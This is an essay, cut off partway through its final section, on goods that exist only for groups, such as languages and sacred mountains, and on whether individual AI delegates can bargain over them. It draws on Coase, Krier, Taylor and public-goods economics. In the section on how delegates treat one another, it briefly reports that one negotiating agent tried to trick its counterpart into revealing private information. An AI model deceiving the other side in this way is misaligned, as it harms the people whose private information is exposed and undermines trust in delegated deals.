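# Goods That Exist Only for a Group, and Whether Individual AI Delegates Can Bargain Over Them

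## AI delegates and the kinds of good that people share

Some things people value, such as a coat or a salary, belong to individuals. Others exist only while a group sustains them. A language needs people who speak it to one another, a festival needs a congregation to hold it, and a neighbourhood gets its character from its residents together. Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about what makes such goods valuable. Some think the value consists entirely of what the good does for individual people. Others think part of the value belongs to the group and cannot be found by asking the members one by one.

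The disagreement matters in practice whenever someone has to bargain over a good of this kind, for example with a mining company or a school board. It would matter more under a recent proposal to give every person an AI delegate, which would negotiate and make agreements on that person's behalf. Millions of delegates would bargain over noise, traffic, building and pollution, and their agreements would replace many rules that governments now impose. If some goods exist only for a group, delegates that each answer to one person may be the wrong parties to bargain over them, even if everyone has one.

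### Settling conflicts by payment

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier bases the case for AI delegates on an idea from the economist Ronald Coase. (Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) When one person's activity harms another, governments usually respond with a ban, a tax or a permit. Coase thought the two parties could make a private deal instead, if bargaining took little time, effort and money.

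Suppose a factory earns $100 a day from a smoky furnace, and the smoke does $60 of harm a day to the one neighbour downwind. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory can offer $80 for permission to run the furnace, and both come out ahead. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the neighbour would pay at most $60 to stop it, so the factory refuses and the furnace still runs. If the harm were $150, the furnace would stop in both cases. A neighbour with the right to clean air would refuse the factory's offer of at most $100, and a neighbour without that right would pay the factory between $100 and $150 to shut the furnace down. The starting right affects only who pays whom. This example illustrates the Coase theorem, the general result that parties will put a resource to its most valuable use, whoever held the rights at the start, when bargaining costs nothing and everyone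 knows who holds which rights.

The example leaves out the cost of bargaining and assumes that the neighbour can afford to pay. People have to find one another, agree on terms and see that everyone keeps to them, and economists call the costs of doing so transaction costs. The $80 deal creates $40 of gain, so it would not be worth making if legal fees were $50. A neighbour with only $20 to spare cannot buy out the factory, even if her minimum price (the smallest payment for which she would give up clean air, if she had a right to it) is $150. Whether she breathes smoke therefore depends on who starts with the right. Krier accepts this point. Poor people may sell cheaply because they need cash, and people tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to get it, so Krier treats who starts with which right as a constitutional question.

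AI delegates would lower transaction costs. Each delegate would learn its person's preferences through long conversation and continual correction, then trade on them in fractions of a second. In one of Krier's examples, the delegate for a parent of a child with asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery company's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour and takes the cheaper option. When a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, the delegates on the street drop their price to zero or below. A billionaire who wants a public beach for a private party would have to make an open offer to everyone who would lose access. If a factory plans to emit more smoke, the delegates of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and quote a single price for all of them. The obvious way to set that price is to add up the residents' minimum prices, which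 works well if what they stand to lose is a sum of separate losses.

Krier would let willingness to pay decide commercial matters, such as delivery routes, but would give each person one equal vote, regardless of wealth, on matters that touch a community's values. Krier's example of such a value is the character of a neighbourhood. A few paragraphs later, a developer wants to put an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood, and Krier calls the dispute "a simple matter of economics". The developer's agent looks for the price at which every homeowner would agree, and the project goes ahead if the developer can pay it. Krier does not explain why payment, rather than a vote, decides this question of neighbourhood character.

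Voting and paying for consent can lead to opposite outcomes. Suppose 60 of the 100 homeowners on a street mildly dislike a proposed building and would each accept it for $1,000, while the other 40 do not care. A majority would vote against the building, but the developer could get everyone's consent for $60,000. If instead 10 owners would each demand $100,000 and the other 90 do not care, the building would survive a vote, but a developer who stood to gain less than $1 million would not pay for consent.

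A charitable reader can reconcile the two passages by supposing that a vote first sets the rights and people then trade them. Krier comes close to this when discussing default rights, which start from centuries of court decisions, may be changed by democratic politics, and are then traded by delegates. But someone must still decide which goods the market may divide up after the vote. Voting and trading also both count individuals, whether by ballots or dollars. Even the bargaining club that Krier proposes for homeowners bases its single offer on each owner's private minimum. Krier also draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that govern fisheries and forests by their own local rules. Those communities fit the proposal less well than Coase's neighbours do, because a village's rule for its forest is not a set of prices.

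Krier places some matters outside bargaining altogether. For example, nobody should be able to buy permission to create a pandemic, and the state has to forbid creating one. This category covers threats to civilisation, and Krier does not ask whether a community might include a shrine or a language in it.

Economists who have looked at the same prospect are more guarded about the results. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make searching, haggling and contracting much cheaper. Human negotiators want to finish, but agents are limited by computing power rather than time, so an agent could start negotiating a summer rental a year and a half ahead while carrying on many other negotiations. Agents would also make better market designs practical. One is deferred acceptance, known to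 economists since 1962, which matches people with jobs or partners so that no two parties would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Few markets use it because everyone has to rank all their options, which is tedious for people but would be easy for agents.

Shahidi and colleagues also describe several dangers. If every job-seeker's agent sends out hundreds of polished applications, employers receive more than they can review, and each applicant's sensible choice makes the market worse for all. Sellers may respond to clever agents by making their prices harder to compare. They leave open whether the overall effect on welfare is good or bad. They also point out that some preferences are much harder to pass on to an agent than others. A person selling a house cares mostly about price and speed, while a buyer weighs dozens of things at once, and small errors in describing such complex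 preferences can affect everything the agent does. People's preferences about a language or a place of worship are at least as complex as their preferences about a house.

### How far delegates have come

ARIA, a British public body that funds speculative research, backs this ambition. Its programme thesis (Obadia, 2026) envisages agents that faithfully represent people, each holding its person's private information and negotiating for them. Modest versions already exist. Companies use agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November that consumers can send agents shopping, although some retailers, including Amazon, block them.

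For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude model interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent for each employee then traded for a week without human intervention, and together the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model. The median price was $12, and for the same item the stronger model sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less. People rated deals by either model as equally fair, so those with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Some people's delegates may therefore bargain better than others' without anyone noticing, which would matter a lot if delegates were bargaining over something a whole community uses.

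A second trial, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how well a delegate knows the person it represents. Employees chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The agents traded competently, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they served. Knowing a person longer should help an agent predict her taste in novels. It is less clear that it would help the agent learn what she would accept in exchange for the disappearance of her grandmother's language, because she may not have an answer herself.

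How delegates should treat one another is also unsettled. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms on how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, over things such as jobs and leases, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026). In one of them, an agent tried to trick its counterpart into revealing private information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as good at using one another like tools but clumsy at dealing with one another as lasting peers with their own goals.

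Nearly everything offered in the staff trials, such as a snowboard, a broken bicycle and a bag of ping-pong balls, had a single owner who could hand it over. One employee's agent offered a free day out with her dog, which is closer to a shared activity, but it still needed only two people's consent.

### Kinds of shared good

Economists call a good public if nobody can keep other members of the group from using it and one person's use leaves no less for the rest. Clean air is an example, because a resident who paid nothing towards a filter on the factory chimney breathes the same air as one who paid, and leaves no less of it for him. Deneulin and Townsend (2007), in *Public goods, global public goods and the common good*, give the example of street lighting and add that few goods are purely public, since crowding eventually spoils most of them. Because people benefit whether or not they pay,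 each has a reason to let the others pay, and so does an AI delegate that faithfully serves one of them.

A network good becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. One telephone is useless, but *n* telephones allow *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, so ten subscribers have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. A network good need not be a public good, because the telephone company can cut off anyone who does not pay. The users of a network good also do not have to enjoy it together, since a debt collector gets full value from a call that the debtor would rather not have answered.

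A convivial party is a participatory good, meaning that it consists in an activity that several people must share. The term comes from the legal philosopher Denise Réaume. According to the *Group Rights* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Réaume's test is whether one person's enjoyment of the good depends on other people's enjoying it too. A party passes this test because nobody can enjoy conviviality alone or among people who wish they were elsewhere. Clean air fails it because a person benefits from breathing it whether or not anyone else does.

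Deneulin and Townsend make a similar distinction based on how people produce the good. Builders cooperate on a road because it is efficient, and afterwards each driver can use the road alone. An orchestra's performance cannot be separated from the cooperation that produces it, because the performance consists of playing together. They also describe a village with a new well, where the women no longer need to walk a long way for water but sometimes choose to walk anyway for each other's company, which the well does not provide.

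Overuse wears out a public good, whereas a participatory good suffers when people withdraw. Deneulin and Townsend contrast scientific knowledge, which stays available after the research stops, with solidarity, which ends when people stop practising it. A bargainer protecting a road has to worry about damage and overuse, while one protecting an orchestra has to worry about players leaving, as each is normally free to do.

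The philosopher Charles Taylor makes the stronger claim that some goods are "irreducibly social", meaning that nobody can explain their value as a sum of goods to separate individuals. Language is the usual example, because of the shared meanings it makes available. Writers on group rights have used Taylor's term in much the same way as Réaume's "participatory", but Réaume's term describes how people come to enjoy a good, while Taylor's describes what its value consists in. A dinner party, for example, is participatory, but the host could still work out its value by asking each guest how the evening went and adding up the answers.

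A good can be of several kinds at once. A language is a public good among its speakers, because none of them can exclude the others and no one uses it up. It is also a network good, because every new speaker is another person to talk to, and conversation in it is a participatory good. Whether a language is also irreducibly social is disputed, and showing that it is public, networked and participatory does not prove Taylor right.

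### What "cannot be divided" means

People who call a shared good indivisible may mean any of four things. The first is that nobody can physically split it, as two farmers cannot split a live horse. The second is that one person's enjoyment depends on other people's, as at the party. The third is that its value is not a sum of values to individuals, which is Taylor's claim about language. The fourth is that no member alone has the authority to dispose of it, as when two sisters inherit a house together and neither can sell the whole of it if the other objects.

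Each meaning gives a bargainer a different problem. The farmers can sell the horse and divide the money. A deal about the party has to keep enough guests in the room. The sisters both have to sign. A problem that more signatures and better terms cannot fix arises only if the value is not a sum, because then no collection of individual prices, however honest, measures what is at stake.

The table applies the four meanings to four goods.

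| | Nobody can physically split it | Enjoyment depends on others' enjoyment | Value is not a sum of individual values | No member alone may dispose of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air over a town | Yes | No | Probably false | Yes, for the air as a whole |
| A language | Nothing physical to split | For the most part | Disputed | Yes |
| A sacred mountain | No | Sometimes | Disputed | Yes by custom, not always in law |
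| A tradition | Nothing physical, though it can branch | Partly | Disputed | Yes |

Clean air is physically indivisible for practical purposes, since the air over a town mixes and no resident can fence off a share. Its total value, however, seems to be just the sum of its value to each resident. No resident can authorize a factory to pollute everyone's air, but each can waive her own objection, and if all of them did so, the factory might wrong nobody by polluting. The factory therefore needs many consents, which it can collect one at a time.

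The question of physically dividing a good hardly arises with a language, because each person can learn all of it without leaving less for others. Enjoying a language mostly depends on other people, although a scholar can take great pleasure in reading a dead one alone. Nobody has the authority to sell or abolish a language, but every speaker is fully entitled to stop speaking it and to raise children in another. If enough speakers do so, the language dies out without anyone having sold or abolished it.

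A sacred mountain is nearly the opposite of clean air, because it can be divided. A quarry company can haul it away and a surveyor can mark it out in lots, which is why it may need defending. A pilgrim can pray there alone, but a ceremony for the whole community cannot be held without the community. The mountain's value raises a problem that a language's does not, because a believer may hold that the mountain is holy whether or not anyone benefits from it. In that case its value is neither a sum of benefits to individuals nor a benefit to the group, and a bargainer for the group would know no more about the right price than a bargainer for one pilgrim. Custom may forbid any member, or even all the members together, to sell the mountain, while the land registry lists a single owner who can legally sell it.

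A tradition, such as a style of weaving that masters pass on to apprentices, can divide even though it isn't a physical object. Two schools can descend from one founder and each be complete. The last weaver in a tradition may still enjoy weaving alone, but the tradition will end with her unless someone else learns it. No single weaver can sell the tradition or end it for the rest. It is harder to decide whether all the weavers now alive could do so together, because earlier weavers left it to them and later ones might have wanted it.

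Showing that a good fits one of these meanings usually does not show that it fits another. For example, a good's value can be a sum of individual benefits even when each person's enjoyment depends on the other's. Suppose two friends at dinner each get 2 units of pleasure from the food, plus half of whatever pleasure the other is having. Each ends up with 4, since 4 = 2 + ½ × 4, and the dinner is worth 8, the sum of their pleasures, though neither could have enjoyed it as much if the other had not enjoyed it too. Joint authority does not imply a value beyond that sum either. The sisters who own a house together cannot sell it separately, but the house may be worth nothing to either of them beyond her half of the price. Conversely, the registered owner of the sacred mountain has sole legal authority over it, but if the believers are right, its value is not a sum of anybody's benefits.

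### From the good to the bargainer

The case for keeping individual delegates away from shared goods depends on inferences of this sort. It ends with a group agent: an organised group, or a system acting for it, that forms its own judgments and aims by a settled procedure and acts on them. In its simplest form the case is a chain of four steps:

1. The good is collective, because it exists only through a group.
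2. So its value is collective, and is not a sum of its values to the members.
3. So the claim to it is collective, and belongs to no member separately.
4. So the bargainer must be collective: a group agent has to negotiate over the good, and a set of AI delegates cannot.

Each of these inferences needs its own argument. The good of the dinner exists only because the two friends share it, yet its value is still the sum of its value to each friend. To show that a language is different, Taylor would have to identify something it has that the dinner lacks.

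A claim that belongs to no member separately may be held jointly by the members or by the group as a single entity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a mistake to suppose that a good people can only have together must serve an irreducible interest of the group, or that only an irreducible group can hold a right to it. The members' interests, taken jointly, can ground the right. If that is correct, one can accept that a language is a collective good and that its speakers have a joint claim to it without accepting that the group exists as an entity beyond its speakers.

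The holder of a claim does not have to be the one who bargains over it. A small child can own a house, for example, while a guardian negotiates its sale. People who hold a claim jointly could each instruct an AI delegate and make any agreement depend on everyone's consent, which would respect the joint claim without creating a group agent. A group agent may also be worth having when the good at stake is not shared. A trade union, for instance, bargains as one body over wages that are paid to each member individually.

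## Charles Taylor's argument that some goods are irreducibly social

Charles Taylor published "Irreducibly Social Goods" in 1990, in a volume on public policy edited by Geoffrey Brennan and Cliff Walsh, and reprinted it in 1995 in his collection *Philosophical Arguments*. He argues that two kinds of good are irreducibly social. One is a culture, including its language, which makes it possible for people to value things such as frankness or heroism. The other is a relationship such as friendship, which exists only if the people in it share an understanding that it is worth having. Taylor defines few of his main terms, and Vuille (2013) devotes much of a master's thesis, *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social*, to working out what he could have meant.

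### The view Taylor opposes

Taylor argues against welfarism, the view that a state of affairs is good only to the extent that it gives people happiness or satisfaction. He finds this view in utilitarian philosophy and welfare economics, where many writers treat it as too obvious to need a defence. Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995) Notes, Questions & Answers & #7*, identifies consequentialism and atomism among the assumptions behind it. Consequentialists hold that only the consequences of an action make it right or wrong. Atomists hold that any whole has to be understood through its parts. If a policy is good for a society made up of Ann, Ben and Carla, an atomist about value concludes that its goodness consists entirely in its being good for each of them.

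Taylor agrees that many goods, including public goods, work like this. Suppose spring floods cost each of ten cottage owners on a stream $3,000 a year. A dam that stops the floods is worth $30,000 a year to them, which is the sum of their individual savings, with nothing to add for the group. The dam protects either all the cottages or none, but only because of the technology available. Taylor imagines a force field that keeps the water off his property alone while his neighbours are still flooded. His dry cottage would be the same good to him as if the dam had protected it.

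Taylor says the same about national defence in an essay from the previous year, "Cross-Purposes: The Liberal-Communitarian Debate". A person who could somehow arrange security for himself alone would have the same security he now gets from the army and the police. Taylor calls such goods convergent because the interests of many separate people happen to converge on them.

### From shared meanings to the value of a culture

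Taylor's argument about cultures has roughly five steps:

1. Some of the acts and experiences that people value are possible only against a background of meanings that a culture supplies.
2. That background is a feature of the society as a whole, and is not a collection of facts about its members one by one.
3. If the acts and experiences are good, so is the culture that makes them possible.
4. The culture is more than an instrument for producing them, because without it nobody could have them or even conceive of them.
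5. So the culture is good in itself, and since it is a feature of the whole society, its goodness is irreducibly social.

The first step rests on a distinction between plain events and meaning events. A plain event can happen whatever anyone understands by it, while a meaning event needs shared background meanings that settle what counts as an instance of it. In Vuille's example, a man can raise and wave his right hand alone on a desert island, but he can greet someone by waving only if another person is there and people in his society treat the gesture as a greeting. Taylor's own example is the remark that a woman is sophisticated. Neolithic farmers in Syria could not have said this of anyone, because their language had no such way of classifying people.

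The farmers could not have built a pyramid either, but only because they had too few workers. No number of extra farmers would have made the remark about sophistication possible. Keba (2010) emphasises this difference in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, noting that Taylor regards culture as a condition of human action and does not claim that it causes people's actions.

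Values can depend on a background too. Nobody can aim at authentic self-expression without some notion of authenticity, whereas enjoying vanilla ice cream requires no particular culture. Taylor thinks that people in a strict hierarchy, such as medieval Japan, would have found frank and equal relations baffling or even wrong.

Vuille objects that Taylor fails to distinguish acts that need a cultural background in order to happen from acts that need one only so that people can describe them. A man who feeds a lion is brave even if his society has no concept of courage. Vuille is right about this case, but much of the first step still holds, because someone with no idea of courage cannot admire the man for his courage or try to become braver herself. The step holds for goods that people have to understand in order to enjoy, such as a frank relationship between equals, but not for goods that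 benefit people even if they don't understand them.

For the second step, Taylor borrows a distinction from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. *Langue* is the system of a language, and *parole* is the particular things people say in it. Someone who says "the bridge is closed" relies on words and grammar that already existed. Keba explains that *langue* therefore can't be treated as the sum of all acts of *parole*, because each utterance gets its meaning from the existing system. The language in turn survives only through people's use of it. Taylor thinks that a culture is related to its members' actions as *langue* is to *parole*.

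The comparison is a good argument about how to explain social life, but Taylor needs a conclusion about value. In "Cross-Purposes", he himself distinguishes the question of whether facts about individuals explain a social practice from the question of whether the value of a social good consists of its values to individuals. Nobody could explain the offside rule in football by examining the players one at a time and ignoring the rules of the game, yet all the rule's value may come from the better matches it gives players and spectators. So someone who thinks that all value is value to individuals can accept everything Taylor says about *langue*.

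The third and fourth steps are meant to close this gap. A dam is valuable only for its effects, and any other way of stopping the floods would do as well. Taylor thinks a culture is different, because nothing else could produce a certain kind of self-sacrificing heroism or a certain experience of art. Without the culture, people could not even conceive of either. He concludes that anyone who judges the heroism good must also accept that the cultures that make it conceivable are good in themselves. He then returns to the force field. Better technology might keep one cottage dry, but it makes no sense to imagine a technology that gives one person a culture and leaves everyone else without it.

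Vuille replies that a society can easily deprive someone of the benefits of its culture, for example by denying her an education, and that a despot might keep nearly all the benefits for his family. This is true, but Taylor's point concerns what it takes to supply the good. Even a culture that benefits only the despot's family needs many people to keep it going. The despot's case does show that a good can need a whole society to sustain it and still benefit very few people.

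Rothfork gives another reason why it is hard to separate a culture from the experiences it makes possible. A person finds out what music or physics has to offer only by giving years of her life to it, and those years change what she is able to appreciate. She cannot know in advance what she will get, so she cannot compare it with other ways of getting the same thing. If asked for her minimum price before she starts, she could only make a poor guess, and an AI delegate that knew all her present preferences could do no better. But what she eventually gets from music may still be simply a benefit to her.

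### Whether a condition of good things is good in itself

The argument is weakest where Taylor moves from "nobody could have these goods without the culture" to "the culture is good in itself". Vuille offers matter as a counterexample. Nobody could drink coffee, watch a film or listen to music without it, and nothing could replace it, yet people who enjoy coffee do not value matter for its own sake. Taylor could answer that matter plays no part in what the coffee drinker appreciates, whereas a person who admires heroism is using her culture's idea of heroism.

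That is a real difference, but self-sacrificing heroism is a counterexample closer to Taylor's own case. In a world without danger or loss, nobody could perform it or would have any use for the idea. Heroism depends on danger as closely as on a culture that honours heroes, but few people would conclude that danger is good in itself.

The same reasoning applies to bad things. If a culture is good because it makes heroism possible, it should also be bad because it makes humiliation possible. A culture that enables people to honour one another also enables them to humiliate one another, and the duelling code gave people a reason to kill as well as a way to show courage. Taylor leaves room for this by saying that the culture is good "other things being equal". But deciding whether a culture is good on balance requires weighing the acts and experiences it makes possible against each other, which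 is close to the kind of tally he wanted to avoid.

Taylor also assumes that a culture must be either an instrument or good in itself, but it could be neither. The rules of chess are not a tool for producing games of chess, because following them is part of what playing chess is. But the rules would seem to have no value if nobody had ever got anything out of a game. The members of a culture might likewise find it indispensable and impossible to replace, even though all its value came from what it contributed to their lives.

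Keba has a different objection to the same step. Taylor values culture as the background to human agency, because people cannot choose or act without it. Keba points out that culture has its own background of brute facts about the world. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh had observed that people in some cultures treat death as an ordinary fact of life, while others welcome it as a release or resent it as a sign of human weakness. Keba answers that these are all interpretations of one biological event, and that the event limits how people can understand it. No culture, for example, thinks of death as salty. If people should value whatever makes agency possible, they should value these brute facts too, and Taylor has no good reason to stop at culture.

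Taylor could accept most of this. He does not need culture to be the deepest condition of agency, and there is a practical reason to single it out, since people can neglect or destroy a culture but mortality needs no protection. The objection does confirm that a condition of something good need not itself be good. Keba concludes from it only that an individualist account of people's identities remains possible.

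### Friendship and other common goods

Taylor's argument about friendship does not depend on the step from condition to value. It starts from an example in another essay, "Theories of Meaning". Two strangers sit opposite each other in a hot train compartment, mopping their brows. Each knows that the other is hot and that the other knows it. Then one remarks on the heat and the other agrees. Neither has learned anything, but they are now attending to the heat together. Taylor would say that their experience was convergent before the remark and common after it.

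Friendship needs a common understanding of this sort. Taylor thinks two friends must like each other, be aware of it, and also share an understanding of how they stand with each other, including that their friendship is valuable. He says that love is in danger once the two people no longer seem to value it in the same way. A good of this kind exists "not just for me and for you, but for us".

Taylor uses the term "mediately common goods" for goods that fall between the dam and friendship, in which the sharing is itself part of what people value. "Cross-Purposes" describes a man at a concert who feels that the audience shares his love of the music and expresses it in their applause. The music would be worth hearing at home, but sharing it gives him something he did not expect.

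Taylor also counts democratic self-government as a common good. Citizens who rule themselves as equals need a common understanding that they relate to one another this way and that it is right. This understanding has to cover millions of people who will never meet, which makes it harder to say what it consists in. Vuille argues that a democracy, unlike a friendship, could in principle continue even if its citizens had all come to dislike it.

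Vuille considers two readings of "for us". On the strong reading, two friends form a new unit, and that unit understands the friendship. Vuille rejects this because the friends are still two people, each with their own understanding. On the weak reading, each friend understands the friendship, and their understandings are close enough that "we" is the natural word. Vuille prefers this reading and concludes that a friendship is good for a pair only in the sense that it is good for each of them.

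This conclusion depends heavily on the definitions in Vuille's thesis. Vuille defines a social good as a good for at least two individuals, and then asks whether any social good is something other than a set of goods for individuals. Vuille admits that nothing could pass this test and looks for a better one. The weak reading also needs more content than Vuille gives it. Suppose two neighbours nod to each other every morning. Each secretly treasures the nod and believes that the other is only being polite. The habit is good for both of them, but they are not friends. They lack a relation between them, which nobody could find by describing either of them alone. Taylor is right about this, but an individualist can agree and still say that, if they became friends, the friendship would be good for one neighbour and good for the other.

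Vuille's replacement test uses an imaginary pill that makes people stop caring about something. If everyone except Paul takes a pill against motorways, Paul can still benefit from driving on them as before. If his friend Jean takes a pill against friendship, Paul loses the friendship too, even though he took no pill. The same is true of love, parties and sports competitions. These goods are close to Réaume's participatory goods. Like the dinner between two friends, they can still have a value equal to the sum of what each person gets.

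A language, however, is like the motorways in this respect. Even if every other speaker disliked it and wished for a different one, it would remain useful to anyone who knew it, provided that they all went on speaking it. Vuille sees nothing impossible in a single Quebecker treasuring French while all the others would prefer English for practical reasons. So a language is a common good only if its speakers value it together as well as share it.

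### Whether every good is good for some individual

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas rejects the idea of irreducibly social goods in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He argues that a thing is valuable only if it is valuable to someone, and only individuals have the interests and concerns that make things good for them. People learn a language from one another and speak it together, but each benefits separately. A group has no interests apart from its members' interests, so nothing can be good for a group without being good for its members.

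According to Keba, this misses Taylor's position. Taylor does not believe in a super-person with interests of its own. On Keba's reading, he agrees that goods are always good for individuals, and claims only that nobody can understand the value of some goods by studying those individuals in isolation. People are separate, but they can enjoy some goods only together.

The reply frees Taylor from an implausible belief about groups but leaves him with a weaker thesis than the one in his essay. There he sets out to deny that all goods are ultimately goods of individuals. If Keba is right, Taylor could accept that they are and object only to a careless interpretation of that claim.

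Treating "us" as a true plural may preserve more of the original thesis. When students surround a building, they do it together; no single student surrounds it, and neither does any extra being. Perhaps a friendship or a language can be good for people in this way, so that part of its value is value to all of them together. This would give Taylor an irreducibly social good without a super-person. His examples do not prove that such goods exist, because a friendship is also good for each friend, and Kukathas can say that this accounts for all of its value.

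Kukathas relies on value individualism, the view that whatever is good is good because of what it does for individual lives. The legal philosopher Michael Hartney defends this view in "Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights" (1991). He accepts that communities can matter enormously to their members, but he argues that this is a reason to value communities for their members' sake, not evidence that communities have value of their own.

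A welfarist counts only happiness or satisfaction, while a value individualist can count anything that makes a life go better, including acting bravely at the cost of one's own happiness. Taylor's examples are awkward for a welfarist who thinks of satisfactions as separate items that people might have got in some other way, since nobody can get the satisfaction of friendship without a friend. They are not a problem for Hartney's value individualism, because in each example a culture or a relationship improves somebody's life. To challenge Hartney's view, Taylor would have to describe a culture that had value beyond what it did for anyone, and his essay contains no such case.

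In *The Ethics of Identity* (2005), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah agrees with Taylor about how much people depend on their society. He says that people create themselves, but cannot do so independently of others. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz similarly argues that nobody can live autonomously without an adequate range of worthwhile options. Appiah nevertheless holds that a right is justified by what it does for individuals, understood as people with families and communities. This undercuts Taylor's inference from the social nature of people to a separate class of social goods. If a woman needs her language to be the person she is, that is a strong reason to protect the language for her sake.

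### Some language, or this one

Even if the argument about culture succeeds, it may show only that people need some language and culture, while speakers of a threatened language need a reason to keep their own. The comparison with *langue* does not provide that reason, because English would meet the need for a language as well as French. Similarly, if culture is good because people cannot choose or act without it, any culture in which they can choose and act is enough. A family in Quebec that switched entirely to English would be as capable of action as before, once it had learned English well.

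Taylor clearly wants to defend French in particular. He says Quebec nationalists of every kind see it at least as the background to a life they value, and that some also see it as a common good. Philosophy Now's *The Language Animal by Charles Taylor*, a review of one of his later books, describes the disagreement he grew up with. As he saw it, supporters of English recommended it because so many people understood it, while French speakers thought of their language as part of how they lived. In an interview that Vuille quotes, Taylor says every language has its own sense of humour and conception of the world.

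If he is right about this, a community that changes its language loses jokes, poems and ways of addressing people that it cannot fully replace. That loss is a reason to keep French, but the strength of the reason depends on what French makes possible that English does not, and on what the speakers would gain from English. The same comparison could favour keeping one threatened language and giving up another.

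The argument about friendship does better at explaining why a particular language matters. Meeting someone equally kind does not make up for losing a friend, because the two friends valued this friendship and not just friendship in general. If the speakers of French value it together as theirs, a language that was richer or more useful would not be a replacement. But this good lasts only as long as they go on valuing it together, so it gives no reason to keep the language to a generation that has stopped caring about it. (Whether a society may try to ensure that there will be speakers in future, as Taylor argued and Jürgen Habermas disputed, is a question about continuity.)

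Taylor warns against drawing political conclusions directly from a theory of what society consists of. Sadian (2009), in *Arguing from Identity*, explains that Taylor treats these as separate questions, so someone who thinks that social wholes are more than collections of individuals can still firmly defend individual rights, and an atomist can support strong collective goals. Sadian defends much of Taylor's political thought, with qualifications, but finds that Taylor's account of human identity does not by itself justify state support for particular ways of life that are in decline.

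### Bargaining over a good "for us"

If Taylor is right about common goods, asking people for separate prices can be the wrong way to find out what they stand to lose. Suppose a television producer offers two friends $50,000 each never to speak to each other again. Each could work out a minimum price alone, perhaps with an AI delegate's help. But the friendship's value to each friend depends on what it means to the other, and their common understanding of that value is part of what they would be giving up. They have good reason to talk it over and give a single answer.

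Two friends do not need a third party to represent their friendship, because the friendship is not an additional being with interests of its own. Likewise, a French-speaking town might not need a separate representative if a company offered it money to teach its children in English. If French is good for the townspeople together, they have a reason to decide together, and delegates that each work from one person's private instructions may not give them a way to do so. Anyone arguing that the town needs a bargainer separate from its people would have to show that French is good for the town in some way beyond being good for those people, individually or together. On Keba's reading, Taylor never makes that claim.

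## Whether the value of a shared good can be divided into individual shares

Economists can value a shared good such as the flood dam by asking each person what it is worth to her and adding up the answers. If this works for a language or a festival, AI delegates that each had one person's valuation would together have the information needed to calculate the total value.

### Adding up what each person would pay

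A loaf of bread feeds one buyer, so it is worth baking if that buyer will pay at least what it costs. Everyone on a street uses the same streetlight, so its value is the sum of what they would each pay. The economist Paul Samuelson set out the resulting rule in 1954, that a public good is worth providing if the total people would pay for it is more than its cost. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. Neither would buy it alone, but it is worth 200 to them together, and each gains 25 if they split the cost equally.

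When the amount of a good can vary, the rule applies to each extra unit. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only listeners to a station that broadcasts in their local language, and each weekly hour of broadcasting costs $10.

| Weekly hour | Ann would pay | Ben would pay | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | $6 | $16 |
| Second | $8 | $5 | $13 |
| Third | $6 | $4 | $10 |
| Fourth | $4 | $3 | $7 |

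The station should broadcast for three hours, because the third hour is worth exactly what it costs and a fourth would be worth less than it costs. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl had already proposed sharing the cost by charging each person a price equal to what the last unit is worth to her, so Ann pays $6 an hour and Ben pays $4. At those prices each of them would choose three hours, and their payments cover the $30 cost. Ann pays $18 for broadcasts she values at $24, and Ben pays $12 for what he values at $15. Unlike buyers in a bread market, who choose different amounts at the same price, Ann and Ben pay different prices for the same three hours.

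Lindahl prices also meet Knut Wicksell's standard of fairness. Patten's *Public Good Fairness* explains that Wicksell wanted taxes for most public goods to leave every taxpayer better off. The example of Ann and Ben therefore makes a strong case for individual valuation. They can only have the same broadcasts, but each places a definite value on them and has a definite share of the cost, and neither has a reason to object.

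Ben has a reason to lie. If he says the broadcasts are worthless to him, Ann will buy one hour by herself, and he will get $6 worth of listening for free instead of the $3 he gains by being honest.

Economists have designed schemes that remove this temptation. In the Groves-Clarke mechanism, each person bids what the good is worth to her minus her share of the cost. The group provides the good if the bids add up to at least zero, and each person then receives the sum of everyone else's bids, or pays it if it is negative. Suppose the radio station is worth only 51 to Bob. With a cost share of 75, he bids −24, while Sally bids 25. The bids add up to 1, so the station goes ahead. Bob receives 25 and Sally pays 24, leaving each of them 1 ahead. Since each person's final gain equals the group's total gain, nobody can profit by misstating a value. The drawback is that someone may have to fund the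 payments. If the station is worth 100 to each of them, each bids 25 and receives 25, for a total of 50.

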